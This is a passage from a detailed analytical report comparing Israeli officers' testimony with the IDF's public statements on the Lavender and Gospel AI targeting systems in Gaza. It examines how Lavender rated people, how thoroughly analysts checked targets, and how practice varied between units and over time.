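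He would need to show that rapid strikes on junior suspects shortened the war by roughly eight days for every 1,000 additional deaths they caused. Otherwise, they raised the total death toll. Abraham cites Gaza health ministry figures of some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, almost half the total by early April 2024. That leaves around 900 deaths a week, militants included, for the following four months, so 1,000 deaths is about eight days' toll. If the strikes had shortened the war by several months, they might have saved lives overall.

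Showing that strikes on junior militants weakened Hamas would require knowing how many of the people killed were really militants, how quickly Hamas replaced them, and whether units that lost many junior members stopped fighting sooner than others. The IDF would struggle to establish even the first of these if, as the officers said, it stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed the target. B., one of the officers, doubted the long-term benefit because he expected bereaved families to supply Hamas with recruits.

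Mimran doubts that the tools improve the choice of targets. He believes Western armies must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China, and he told Dwoskin that "for pace, it's a game-changer", but he did not think it was one for quality. This seems inconsistent with his praise for the Gospel, though he may have meant that its targets were uniform without being better than a good human team's. The IDF disagrees, and told the Associated Press that its tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy".

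Analysts could in principle have used the time that software saved in finding suspects to verify them more carefully. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF used its systems to expand and speed up targeting instead of refining it. B.'s account of the pressure for more targets fits this argument.

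## The Israeli military's account: every target independently examined

Since April 2024, the IDF has maintained that its policy always required an analyst to examine every target. It does not defend the brief check, which B. and others thought was good enough for junior militants, in any of its statements. The IDF's wording has varied, and some versions are much easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony than others.

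### The first replies

The longest of the early replies is the one the IDF sent to the Guardian. The IDF said its directives require that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the directives. It denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the database the Guardian had asked about was not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that its procedures required an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected collateral damage for each target.

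The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes an opening sentence that is missing from the copy on the IDF's website. There the IDF called some of the newspaper's claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected "a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law". It did not say which claims were in which group. The difference matters because a claim in the second group could accurately describe what an officer did and be wrong only about whether the rules allowed it.

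In a separate statement to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which Abraham quotes, the IDF described its software as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", repeated that an analyst has to carry out an independent examination, and said that "each target is examined individually". The last claim is about what happens in practice, so a single unexamined target would make it false. But the IDF then discussed weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and may have meant only that assessment, not checking whether the man was a militant.

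Shoshani, the IDF spokesman, added on 7 April that designating a target and deciding to attack it are separate processes, and that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve a target, according to UPI. B. does not mention either of them, but his account is consistent with both being involved. Their additional approvals would protect a wrongly marked man only if they looked at the evidence against him.

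### The procedure as the IDF describes it

The IDF (2024) set out its rules most fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it published on 18 June 2024. It last updated the document on 19 October 2026, so some of the wording may be newer than the original.

The rules come mainly from a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which binds every intelligence officer in the IDF. The IDF paraphrases this document without quoting it. A trained and authorised analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Officers from other professions then give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander is never the person who identified the target. Before the strike, the IDF must take feasible precautions and assess the civilian harm expected from that particular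 attack.

The IDF explains what an examination involves only for the Gospel. When that system suggests a building, the analyst must examine the basis and validity of the suggestion, using the sources behind it and other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could meet this standard by independently assessing the same sources the software used, without finding any new evidence. The IDF does not mention a minimum number of sources in the June statement, so it neither confirms nor denies Dwoskin's report that the requirement for Lavender dropped from two to one.

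The IDF says that a person's inclusion in the Lavender database "cannot be solely relied upon to identify him as a terrorist", but it does not say what additional evidence would be enough. Read very literally, the male check would meet this standard, because an officer who has heard a man's voice has relied on both Lavender and the voice. The word "solely" is therefore a weak safeguard, although the IDF presumably does not intend that reading. Its procedure also requires the analyst to establish that a person belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in the fighting, and his sex is no evidence of either.

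The IDF comes close to answering the officers directly when it says that its tools are never the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". If that was the rule, the sample that showed 90 per cent accuracy could not have justified the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists. The IDF does not mention the sample.

In the June statement, the IDF also attributes to the media the claim that its systems choose strike targets autonomously, and calls this "completely false". Abraham's officers instead described a person who approved the machine's choices with almost no thought, and the IDF cannot rebut that by pointing out that a person was involved.

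### Later denials

The IDF gave its most specific denial to the New York Times in December 2024. Three officers had told Kingsley that in some units, anyone listed in Lavender counted as a confirmed militant. The IDF denied that this was military policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It also said that officers always verified information from the automated systems, and that AI was only ever the starting point of a human-led process. Kingsley paraphrases these remarks, so his article may omit some of the IDF's qualifications.

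The IDF had now gone well beyond describing what its directives require. It was making claims about what officers did and what would have happened to those who did less.

In a 700-word statement to the newspaper, the IDF also acknowledged that the war had affected how it applied its rules. It said that the scale of the Hamas attack, militants hiding among civilians and the tunnels had implications for "the choice of military objectives" and for its ability to take feasible precautions. Verifying a target is one such precaution, but the IDF did not say whether it had this in mind. If it meant verification, it was conceding that officers could not always check as much as in earlier wars, but not that they checked only a target's sex.

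The IDF's reply to the Washington Post was more general. In the text that the NZ Herald carried, the IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate, but it gave no figures. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. This is consistent with B.'s account, since he said he gave a stamp of approval.

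The IDF has since kept to this position. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article on the IDF's response to a 2026 film, reports it again, as does the updated June statement. In a list of frequently asked questions, the IDF says that a human analyst must assess the available intelligence before proposing a target to a commander, but it does not say how much intelligence must be available.

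### What the rules require and what officers did

Most of what the IDF has said concerns its rules. Analysts "must" examine targets, directives "require" it, and regulations "do not permit" technology to decide in place of people. These rules could exist even if every officer in Abraham's article described his own work accurately, because people can ignore rules. The IDF sometimes treats rule and practice as the same thing. Near the start of the June statement, it says that an analyst "always" identifies the target, and further down it says that under its procedure an analyst "must always" do so.

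Units may have broken the procedure under pressure, which would fit both accounts. The officers would then have described their own actions accurately but misunderstood what the IDF required. A fairly junior officer could easily make this mistake, since he might never see the written procedure and would take his immediate superior's instructions as army policy.

Another possible explanation is that the army issued a wartime instruction that overrode the procedure for junior militants, as Abraham's sources said it did about two weeks into the war. The IDF's June statement describes the regulations "in force", which could be accurate even if the rules were different in October 2023, particularly as E. said that the mass strikes on junior militants had ended long before. The denial to the Times is much harder to reconcile with this explanation because it covers past policy.

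Analysts may already have examined the targets before officers like B. saw them, although the IDF does not make this argument and the testimony does not fit it well. The IDF says that its tools use intelligence that analysts have previously "gathered, assessed, and categorized", and Shoshani distinguished designating a target from deciding to attack. B. worked in a target operations room, so his twenty seconds might have been a last look at a man whom an analyst had already approved as a target. Both sides would then be mostly right. But Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so many of them probably had no earlier file, and Abraham's sources described the check that a target was male as the only human supervision. An analyst could also have assessed an intercepted phone call without assessing everyone whom the software later connected to it.

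The IDF's records might not settle the matter even if it published them. In a highly critical +972 Magazine article, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander all approve a name, the file will show three approvals whether they spent seconds or hours on it. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know what evidence each of them had opened and for how long.

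The pace of the bombing does not prove that individual assessment was impossible, either. The 12,000 targets that the IDF announced on 2 November 2023 average about 450 a day. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers and commanders, told Dwoskin that the IDF was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the peak. Even at that rate, 30 commanders sharing the decisions would each have had about 15 minutes per target. The number 30 is only illustrative, but the 7 October order gave this authority to mid-ranking officers, so there may have been many of them. Time was probably a tighter constraint for the analysts, who had to identify each person before a commander could decide.

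### Which claims the IDF denies

The table sets the officers' main claims against the closest reply from the IDF.

| Officers' claim | The IDF's reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant | It uses no AI system that tries to predict this | Contradiction |
| In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | This was not policy, and superiors would have overruled it | Contradiction |
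| The only required check on a junior militant was his sex | An analyst must examine every target | Contradiction, without mentioning the male check |
| Officers applied a fixed collateral damage limit to all junior militants, without weighing each case | It assesses each strike individually | Contradiction |
| Officers had to treat Lavender's mark as an order | Its tools "do not generate orders for strikes" | Recasts the claim |
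| Lavender produced a kill list of suspected militants | The database is not a list of "confirmed" operatives | Recasts the claim |
| The IDF bombed suspected militants at home as a first option | It has no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | Recasts the claim |
| The check took about twenty seconds | None | No answer |
| The army approved Lavender's lists after checking a sample | None | No answer |
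| Officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets | None | No answer |
| The IDF stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants | It investigates "exceptional incidents" | No direct answer |

The IDF and the officers contradict each other most sharply over Lavender's ratings. That dispute concerns what the software does, so a gap between rules and practice could not explain it. Their accounts of collateral damage conflict only partly, because an officer can assess each strike individually and still work under a ceiling that depends on the target's rank. The four risk levels in Kingsley's investigation are ceilings of this kind. The IDF does contradict the officers' further claim that nobody weighed the individual case.

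The IDF denied reworded versions of the officers' claims, which are easy to mistake for denials of the claims themselves. It said that its software does not order strikes, but the officers used "order" to mean an instruction to accept the machine's identification of militants. It also denied that the database lists confirmed operatives, but the officers had complained that they could treat unconfirmed suspects as confirmed. The IDF rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing people in their homes on an enormous scale. It did not deny bombing junior militants in their homes, which the order of 7 October allowed.

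The IDF has not said how long an examination takes, at minimum or on average. It also has not said what an analyst must find before classing a person in Lavender as a militant, or whether it ever permitted a shorter procedure for junior militants. It may have good reasons for withholding some of this information, since details of its methods could help militants avoid detection.

The IDF has not said in any of these statements how many marked people analysts rejected. That number would be less sensitive, and it would be better evidence than another description of the rules. If one name in ten was wrong, as in the sample that Abraham's sources described, a perfect examination of all 37,000 would have removed about 3,700. A figure near that would seriously damage the officers' account, while a figure close to zero would support it.

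### How superiors would have noticed

Superiors could overrule an analyst for relying on Lavender alone only if they could tell the analyst had done so. Former senior officials told Dwoskin that intelligence reports to the leadership did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," said one of them, who was not sure that the person preparing the report knew the difference. An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, so perhaps an immediate superior could too. But senior commanders could not have seen from these reports that corroboration was missing.

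By the officers' account, superiors were also pressing for more targets, so they had little to gain by sending names back. The IDF may still be right that some superiors did send names back, and a single such case would help its argument, but Kingsley's article does not include one.

Mistakes missed at this stage were unlikely to be discovered after the strike. Abraham's article, as reprinted by the website Green Social Thought, quotes an intelligence source who had spoken to Local Call for an earlier investigation. The source said that, except after strikes on senior Hamas operatives, officers received a report from the air force on whether the building had blown up, "and that's it". Eleven officers involved in target selection told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The IDF's promise to investigate exceptional incidents is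 of limited use here, because a strike on the wrong man would look like any other unless someone identified him.

Kingsley knew of only two officers the IDF had dismissed over the air campaign. They had overseen a drone strike that killed several foreign aid workers whom officers had mistaken for militants. Foreign governments and employers could say immediately who those victims were, but a Palestinian whom Lavender had marked by mistake had no comparable advocate, and the IDF's files would have listed him as a suspected militant.

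In December 2024 the IDF said that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. Nobody had been charged by then, and Kingsley does not report whether the panel was examining how analysts had identified the targets. The Guardian later asked how Unit 8200 ensures that its machine learning models do not make inaccuracies and biases worse. The IDF did not respond, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The safeguards the IDF lists in its June statement are assessment by an analyst, review and approval by authorised personnel, and consideration of legal, humanitarian and operational factors. All of these come before the strike, and the IDF does not mention any audit of whether analysts had done the examinations its procedure requires.

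## Whether Lavender identifies militants or only stores intelligence about them

How an analyst should examine a marked person depends on what Lavender provides. The officers say it scores how likely someone is to be a militant, while the IDF describes it as a database of intelligence the military already had. The evidence that Lavender scores people is strong, although nobody outside the IDF has inspected the software. It is probably a database as well.

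### How the scoring works

By the officers' account, Lavender is a fairly ordinary piece of machine learning. Its engineers do not write down what a militant looks like. They supply examples, and the software works out what the examples have in common. Abraham's article gives these steps:

1. Engineers feed in data on people whom Israeli intelligence already regards as members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
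2. The software picks out characteristics of these people, known as features.
3. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
4. It gives almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100, and someone with several incriminating features gets a high one.
5. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a marked person.

The 37,000 marked people, about 1.6 per cent of the population, were therefore those above the threshold at one moment. B. called this number the peak and said that it "changed all the time", depending on where the IDF set the threshold.

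His explanation combines two changes. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely. Defining "Hamas operative" more broadly, which B. said also happened, may change which traits the software scores highly. If engineers add police officers to the training examples, other police officers will score highly even if the threshold stays the same. An officer who saw only the scores could not tell that the definition had changed.

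Human Rights Watch identifies the method in a lecture by a Unit 8200 officer as "positive unlabeled learning". Bekker and Davis (2018) define this as learning from positive examples and unlabelled ones, which may be either positive or negative. Human Rights Watch misleadingly describes the unlabelled data as negative. In Gaza, the unlabelled people would be everyone whom Israel had not identified as a militant, including the missed militants whom the system was meant to find.

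It is difficult to turn a Lavender score into a probability without knowing what share of all militants is on Israel's list of known militants. Suppose 10 per cent of the people with a certain combination of features are on the list. If the list is a random sample of one in five of all militants, about half the people with those features are militants. If it includes only one in eight, the share is 80 per cent. The data look the same in both cases, so engineers need an outside estimate or further assumptions to tell them apart.

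Israel's list was unlikely to be a random sample of militants, because the IDF had not routinely tracked junior ones before the war. The software may have been trained mainly on senior or closely watched people and then used to find junior militants. It could still have ranked residents usefully if it put them in roughly the right order. But no source establishes that a rating of 80 meant an 80 per cent chance of being a militant.

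### The evidence for scoring

The best evidence is a lecture that an IDF officer, named in press reports only as Colonel Yoav, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, eight months before the war. Abraham obtained the slides, and The Jerusalem Post reported at the time how the colonel described the method. His unit took "original subgroups", identified their close circle of personal connections, calculated features, ranked the results and set thresholds. Intelligence officers gave feedback that improved the algorithm, and classified digital platforms were then used to locate the targets.

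Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes Yoav on a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the IDF had already incriminated. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. He also said that digital methods helped produce 200 new "target assets" during the May 2021 fighting. That term may cover places as well as people.

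Nobody was arguing about Lavender when he gave the lecture, so he had no reason to shape his description to fit either side. He probably didn't make up the method, which his slides also show, though he may have exaggerated how well the system worked because he was promoting his unit's achievements at a technology conference.

None of these accounts quotes Yoav naming the system. Human Rights Watch believes, based on its similarity to Lavender, that it was either Lavender or another tool that relies on the same technology. But Yoav's method, as The Jerusalem Post reported it, began with a group and the people close to it, whereas Abraham's sources said almost everyone in Gaza received a rating. The IDF may have widened the system after 2021, or Yoav may have simplified it for his audience.

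The purpose of the threshold is uncertain too. Abraham quotes Yoav as saying that the unit determines "the threshold [at which to attack a target]", but Abraham added the words in brackets. The Jerusalem Post quotes Yoav as saying only that they "determine thresholds". A threshold could just as well be the point at which an analyst should start investigating someone. The claim that a high score was enough for an attack therefore depends on the wartime officers' testimony, not on the lecture.

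Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, had described such a system in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book he published in 2021 as "Brigadier General Y.S." Davies and McKernan, in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, traced the book to a private Google account in his name and confirmed with multiple sources that he wrote it. The book includes a short guide to building a "target machine", with examples of the "hundreds and thousands" of features that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. People choose the first features, and the machine later finds more. Sariel expected such a machine to produce tens of thousands of targets, but wanted humans to decide whether to attack them.

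According to Dwoskin, Sariel wrote the book during a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington and took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. The book is good evidence of what he wanted to build, but weaker evidence of what his unit built. This matters because Abraham's article takes the details about WhatsApp groups and frequent moves from the book, while the officers spoke more generally of communication patterns.

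Three people familiar with the IDF's systems later told Dwoskin that Lavender itself uses these features. They said it gives each person a score estimating how likely they are to belong to a militant group, and that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently switching addresses and phone numbers could raise it. They spoke months after Abraham's article appeared, so they could have been repeating what they had read. But they also listed being named in Hamas files as a feature, which Abraham does not mention. This suggests that at least one of them knew the system independently.

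Dwoskin also dates Lavender's development to 2020, so it could be the tool that Yoav said the IDF used in 2021. Abraham writes that the IDF developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war. Both accounts could be partly right if the IDF adapted an existing system after 7 October.

B.'s remarks about the changing total are further evidence that Lavender scores people. The number of people in an ordinary database changes when someone adds or deletes entries. If Lavender's total can grow because an officer lowers a threshold, the system must already have ranked the people who were below it.

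### The evidence for a database

In its June 2024 document, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says the database helps analysts connect data points about members of armed groups but produces no intelligence they could not otherwise obtain. By this description, Lavender saves analysts from searching several archives separately but does not itself estimate whether someone is a militant.

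The strongest outside support for the view that Lavender only stores intelligence comes from the New York Times. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the newspaper that Israel had long maintained databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. Officers used such information to work out which phones to listen to. The article does not mention scores or training data in connection with Lavender, and the automated system it describes in most detail is the Gospel.

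But Kingsley's 16 sources were describing a group of databases, so some may not have used Lavender or known how names got into it. An officer in an infantry division who needed a phone number could have used Lavender every day without seeing a score. Someone who trained the software or chose the threshold would describe it differently. Kingsley's account therefore confirms that Lavender stored records about people, but it is only weak evidence that no algorithm had selected those people.

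In its account, the IDF does not explain how people are added to the database. In April 2024 it said that Lavender produces "layers of information on the military operatives of terrorist organizations". A person or software must first decide who might be an operative. The IDF says only that its tools use intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised.

That description is hard to apply to everything Unit 8200 was collecting. Dwoskin reports that the unit's effort to automate targeting took in billions of signals from aircraft, underground sensors and intercepted communications, along with social media profiles, chat groups and known contacts. Analysts cannot have assessed each item first. They may have assessed the sources in general, or only the material that went into Lavender.

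The IDF also says that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, which increased the risk of mistaking a civilian for a militant. Some entries could be outdated despite regular updates, particularly because people kept moving and changing phones during the war, so an analyst could not safely assume that a record was current.

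The IDF acknowledges that the Gospel makes suggestions, and its June document says the system points analysts towards objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". The IDF therefore accepts that its software estimates whether a building might have military significance, but in April it denied that any of its AI systems tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Neither the June document nor its October 2026 update repeats that denial. Both say that Lavender does not select targets on its own and cannot be the sole basis for choosing one, but this could also be true of a system that scores people. The IDF may have wanted to answer a different accusation, but the longer June document contradicts the officers less directly than the April statement did.

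### Scores inside a database

Most of the evidence fits a system in which an algorithm scores people and stores the results in a database. An analyst who looked someone up would find a phone number, an address and perhaps a photograph, along with a score or a label marking the person as a suspected militant. The officers would be describing the algorithm that produces the label, and the IDF would be describing the database where analysts read it.

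The testimony already points towards this arrangement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, a summary of the Guardian's report, says that, according to multiple sources, Lavender created a database of tens of thousands of people. Washington Post sources also described Lavender both as a system that identifies militants and as a store of intelligence. In the NZ Herald's version of the investigation, Lavender scores people, but a soldier also describes software that compared photographs of people in their homes with images in "the Lavender database".

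Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the IDF's wording. Elliott, a war crimes researcher who served in the Australian Army, thinks the "layers" may resemble the cafés that appear when someone presses the coffee button on a digital map, where software selects which places to show. He thinks the IDF correctly describes what the tools were designed to do, while the officers describe how the army used them.

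Elliott imagines a person declaring that a Hamas member has attributes X, Y and Z, and a machine finding everyone who fits. In Yoav's lecture, the machine learned from examples. Analysts can read and criticise a written rule, but a learned model may combine hundreds of features in ways that are hard to put into words.

In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox accused Elliott of accepting anonymous testimony as fact. This is a fair objection to Elliott's conclusions about revenge and haste, but it has less force against his reading of Lavender, because that reading relies mainly on the IDF's statement.

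In a 2024 analysis for RUSI, Noah Sylvia interprets the IDF's description of Lavender as referring to a tool that outputs "mere correlations in the data". Such a tool would still involve some inference. For example, it may have to infer from call patterns who is using a phone. Sylvia argues that even if the tool never produced a target, analysts would have to understand how it combined information and how reliable its correlations were.

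Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, classes Lavender as a decision-support system but says that its capabilities cannot be determined precisely because the IDF has not allowed access. Sylvia expects analysis software in general to give a likelihood instead of a yes or no, and thinks the IDF "likely has a threshold" for deciding whether a strike is justified. This is an informed inference from how such systems usually work. Human Rights Watch likewise says that without access it cannot fully know which data raise a person's score. It found IDF data on population movements itself, but its account of Lavender relies on the lecture, Sariel's book and press reports. Sylvia and Human Rights Watch therefore help to explain the officers' account but do not independently confirm it.

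Calling Lavender a database does not remove the contradiction with the IDF's April denial. The denial might be literally true if the IDF does not count a similarity score as a prediction, or does not regard the software as artificial intelligence. It was also in the present tense, so it may not cover a system the IDF had stopped using. But Yoav had described his system as one his unit was "operating today", and according to Human Rights Watch's quotation from the lecture, it was for "finding new terrorists". An ordinary reader of the denial would conclude that no such system existed.

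### Checking a prediction and checking a record

Suppose Lavender marks a man because he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, has changed phones several times and has recently moved twice. An analyst who treats the mark as a record will ask whether these things happened. Even if they all did, the man may still be a civilian, so to check the prediction, the analyst has to ask whether they are good evidence that he is a militant.

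| Information about the man | Checking the record | Checking the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| He shares a WhatsApp group with a militant | Was he really in the group? | Was it a military group, or one for relatives or neighbours? |
| He often changes phones | Did he use all of these phones? | Was he avoiding surveillance, or had he lost or lent them? |
| He often moves | Are the addresses and dates right? | Was he hiding, or was his family fleeing the bombing? |
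| A Hamas file names him | Is the file genuine, and is he the same man? | Was he a fighter, and is he still one? |

The war made some of these features less useful. On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. Moving house or replacing a phone may have helped distinguish militants in peacetime, but both must have become much more common among civilians. Engineers could have adjusted for this. Yoav said his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days in 2021, but no source says whether it made this correction in 2023.

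An analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Dwoskin reports that analysts could open the information behind a prediction. If they found the WhatsApp group there, it explained why the score was high but was not a second reason to believe it. Corroboration would have to come from something the software had not used, such as a call in which the man talked about his role in Hamas's armed wing.

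Human Rights Watch considers the software's criteria "technically impossible to scrutinize", which is probably too strong if analysts could open the underlying data. But the data may not show how much each item counted. Analysts might see ten facts about a man without knowing which two had put him above the threshold. Unless they were only confirming an address, they would need to know that, as well as how often people with similar scores turned out to be militants and whom the engineers had used as examples.

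The IDF has explained how analysts should examine the Gospel's output, but not Lavender's. That makes sense if Lavender is only a database, because it would produce no suggestions to examine. But if the database contains scores, the IDF has not explained how analysts were supposed to test them.

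## How common the minimal check was, and for how long

Whether an analyst questioned a Lavender score depended partly on his unit. Officers told the New York Times that some units insisted on further evidence and others accepted the mark alone, and people who spoke to the Washington Post described a similar range. Their accounts rule out the broadest version of the allegation, that the whole IDF checked only whether a marked person was a man. They also conflict with the IDF's statement to the Times that officers always verified the automated systems' output.

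### Differences between units

The Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. At least eight officers told the newspaper that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some said they would confirm someone as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three said that other units accepted a man's listing in Lavender as enough confirmation.

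A single unit with a stricter rule would show that the minimal check was not universal, so eight officers are enough to establish that. They are much less useful for estimating how many units used it. Kingsley does not count units, and his wording leaves open whether the three officers had served in the lax units or had only heard about them. He also does not mention the check that the target was male, so an officer who listened for a man's voice before approving a name might still have said that the listing was enough.

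Months before the Times published a similar observation, a 2024 RUSI analysis mentioned a belief that IDF procedures, including those for targeting, differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. This is weaker evidence than the officers' statements, but it did not come from the Times.

According to Kingsley, several elite intelligence units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders and commanders, while those in the infantry divisions had to find many low-ranking militants quickly. Checks were therefore probably least thorough where officers handled the most junior suspects, though Kingsley does not say which units followed which rule.

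The stricter rule was also hard to apply, because it required a suspect to mention his role in Hamas's armed wing on a phone that Israel was tapping. In *kill lists* (London Review of Books, September 2024), an intelligence reservist called David remembers that mobile networks were down in the first weeks of the war and that people connected to the armed wing had thrown away their phones. A unit that waited for such an admission probably approved few names.

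David's own unit did passive surveillance until the war began, when the IDF converted it into a targeting unit and the people it had been watching became possible targets. He said that many of them had no part in Hamas's military operations. His commander wanted some kind of success to keep the support of the military leadership, and "they lowered their standards". David does not describe the male check, but his account is first-hand evidence that a unit could loosen its standards for local reasons.

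The share of names that went through the minimal check matters more than the share of units that used it. Suppose three units in ten used it, and each approved five times as many names as a stricter unit. Those three would have approved about two-thirds of all the names. The real figures may have been quite different, but because the check takes only seconds, the share of names approved this way will usually be larger than the share of units using it.

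B. said he did dozens of checks a day. At 50 a day, 53 officers could have gone through all 37,000 names in two weeks, and Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. Even if only a minority of officers used the minimal check, they could have covered most of Lavender's list.

### Lower standards and broken rules

The Washington Post investigation of 29 December 2024, as carried by the NZ Herald, includes accounts of checks that fell short even of the reduced rule, which required one piece of "human-derived intelligence" instead of two. A soldier said that in some cases people in the Gaza division attacked human targets with no corroboration. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

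The Post does not define "human-derived", which may mean information from an informant or anything a human analyst had found and assessed. If it has the second meaning, an officer who overheard a man discussing his role in Hamas would have had one piece of human-derived information, so the stricter units in the Times may have been following the reduced rule. The units that accepted a listing in Lavender would then match the cases without corroboration. On this reading, the two newspapers describe much the same range of practice.

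Their evidence on time is harder to reconcile with B.'s account. The Post reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, but does not say how many people gave that range. Even three minutes is nine times B.'s twenty seconds. The range also covers the Gospel's recommendations, so the longest examinations may have been of buildings, not people. B. worked in a target operations room and may not have belonged to the target centre that the Post describes. The range may also include only targets that somebody vetted.

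The facial recognition that the Post's soldier described was more elaborate than listening for a male voice, but it also failed to establish whether the target was a militant. The matches with photographs in the Lavender database seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people identified were still active members of the organisation.

These statements suggest that the IDF both lowered its standards and, in places, failed to meet them. The reduction from two pieces of intelligence to one was a rule change. The person who mentioned the male check also spoke of what was "required", which implies that someone had authorised it. But the soldier said that the people in the Gaza division who skipped corroboration were poorly trained in using the technology, which sounds more like a failure than a policy.

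The Times offers some support for the view that officers broke the rules. A dozen officers recalled that after the shock of 7 October some of those involved in the counteroffensive became less strict about following military protocol, while some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Five senior officers described the mood with the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking an enemy without restraint. This testimony implies that a protocol still existed, which fits the IDF's claim that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy.

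Kingsley also describes several wartime orders on which targets officers could strike and how many civilians they could endanger. The Times verified the text of these orders with officers familiar with them. He reports no order that allowed units to treat a listing in Lavender as sufficient. This slightly favours the IDF, since a newspaper that had obtained such an order would almost certainly have published it. But Abraham's sources did not say what form the approval took, and it could have been oral or in a document that the Times never saw.

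A local commander's instruction may explain much of the disagreement. If a divisional intelligence chief told his staff to accept Lavender's marks, they would have been following orders, while the high command could truthfully say that it had never adopted the practice. That would not relieve the high command of responsibility for failing to stop it. No source identifies the person who gave such an instruction, so the level at which the IDF authorised the minimal check is unknown.

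### When it began and ended

Abraham's sources give three dates that are hard to reconcile. They said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, or around 21 October 2023. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. A third source said officers entered the first few thousand names into the tracking systems, then added everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks later, once Israeli brigades were in Gaza. The ground invasion began on 27 October.

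Taken literally, the mass bombing ended just as the army approved the lists and before officers had started to track most of the people on them. There are several possible explanations:

- **E. may have counted from the approval.** The mass bombing would then have ended in early November, at about the time the IDF tightened its collateral damage limit. But Abraham's text clearly has him talking about the first week or two "of the war".
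- **Tracking a person did not always lead to a strike.** Officers may have entered tens of thousands of names in November and bombed relatively few of them, especially if the IDF was saving munitions, as E. said.
- **The sources may have served in different places.** The bombing could have stopped in E.'s unit while it continued in others.

The IDF's rules suggest that E.'s dates are too early. The leadership tightened the collateral damage limit for low-ranking militants on 5 November and again by late January, which it would have had little reason to do if these strikes had stopped in October. The rules do not show how many strikes took place, so a small number could have continued after the mass campaign ended.

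The overall pace of the bombing declined gradually, with no collapse after two weeks. The IDF struck about 450 targets a day up to 2 November. Ben Daniel cites the IDF's total of 15,000 by 10 November, which implies about 375 a day in the week or so before that. From then until mid-December, the rate was roughly 250 a day, excluding the week-long ceasefire. These totals include tunnels, rocket launchers and targets near advancing troops, so they could hide a sharp fall in strikes on militants' homes.

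Kingsley's figures for munitions show a similar pattern. Israel fired nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Bombing that needed tens of thousands of names could therefore have lasted until the end of November, but hardly through the following spring. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army was no longer generating junior targets en masse for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes had been damaged or destroyed and most people had left theirs, so the software that linked a man to his family's house had also become less useful.

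Abraham spoke of "many months" in the podcast interview with +972 Magazine, which is a much longer period. E.'s account need not contradict this, because a rule can remain in force after officers have almost stopped using it. If the male check was still the rule in February but the IDF rarely bombed junior militants by then, most of the names would have gone through it in the first weeks.

The minimal check may also have been intermittent. The Post's source said it applied "at certain times", and B. described a threshold that fell on days when targets ran short and a collateral damage limit that fell and rose again. The accounts agree most closely on late October and November 2023, after the approval and while the pace of strikes was still high. No officer gives a date when fuller checks returned.

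### How many people support each claim

The table covers the claims about how widely and for how long the IDF used reduced checks. It includes an IDF reply only where the IDF has addressed the substance of the claim.

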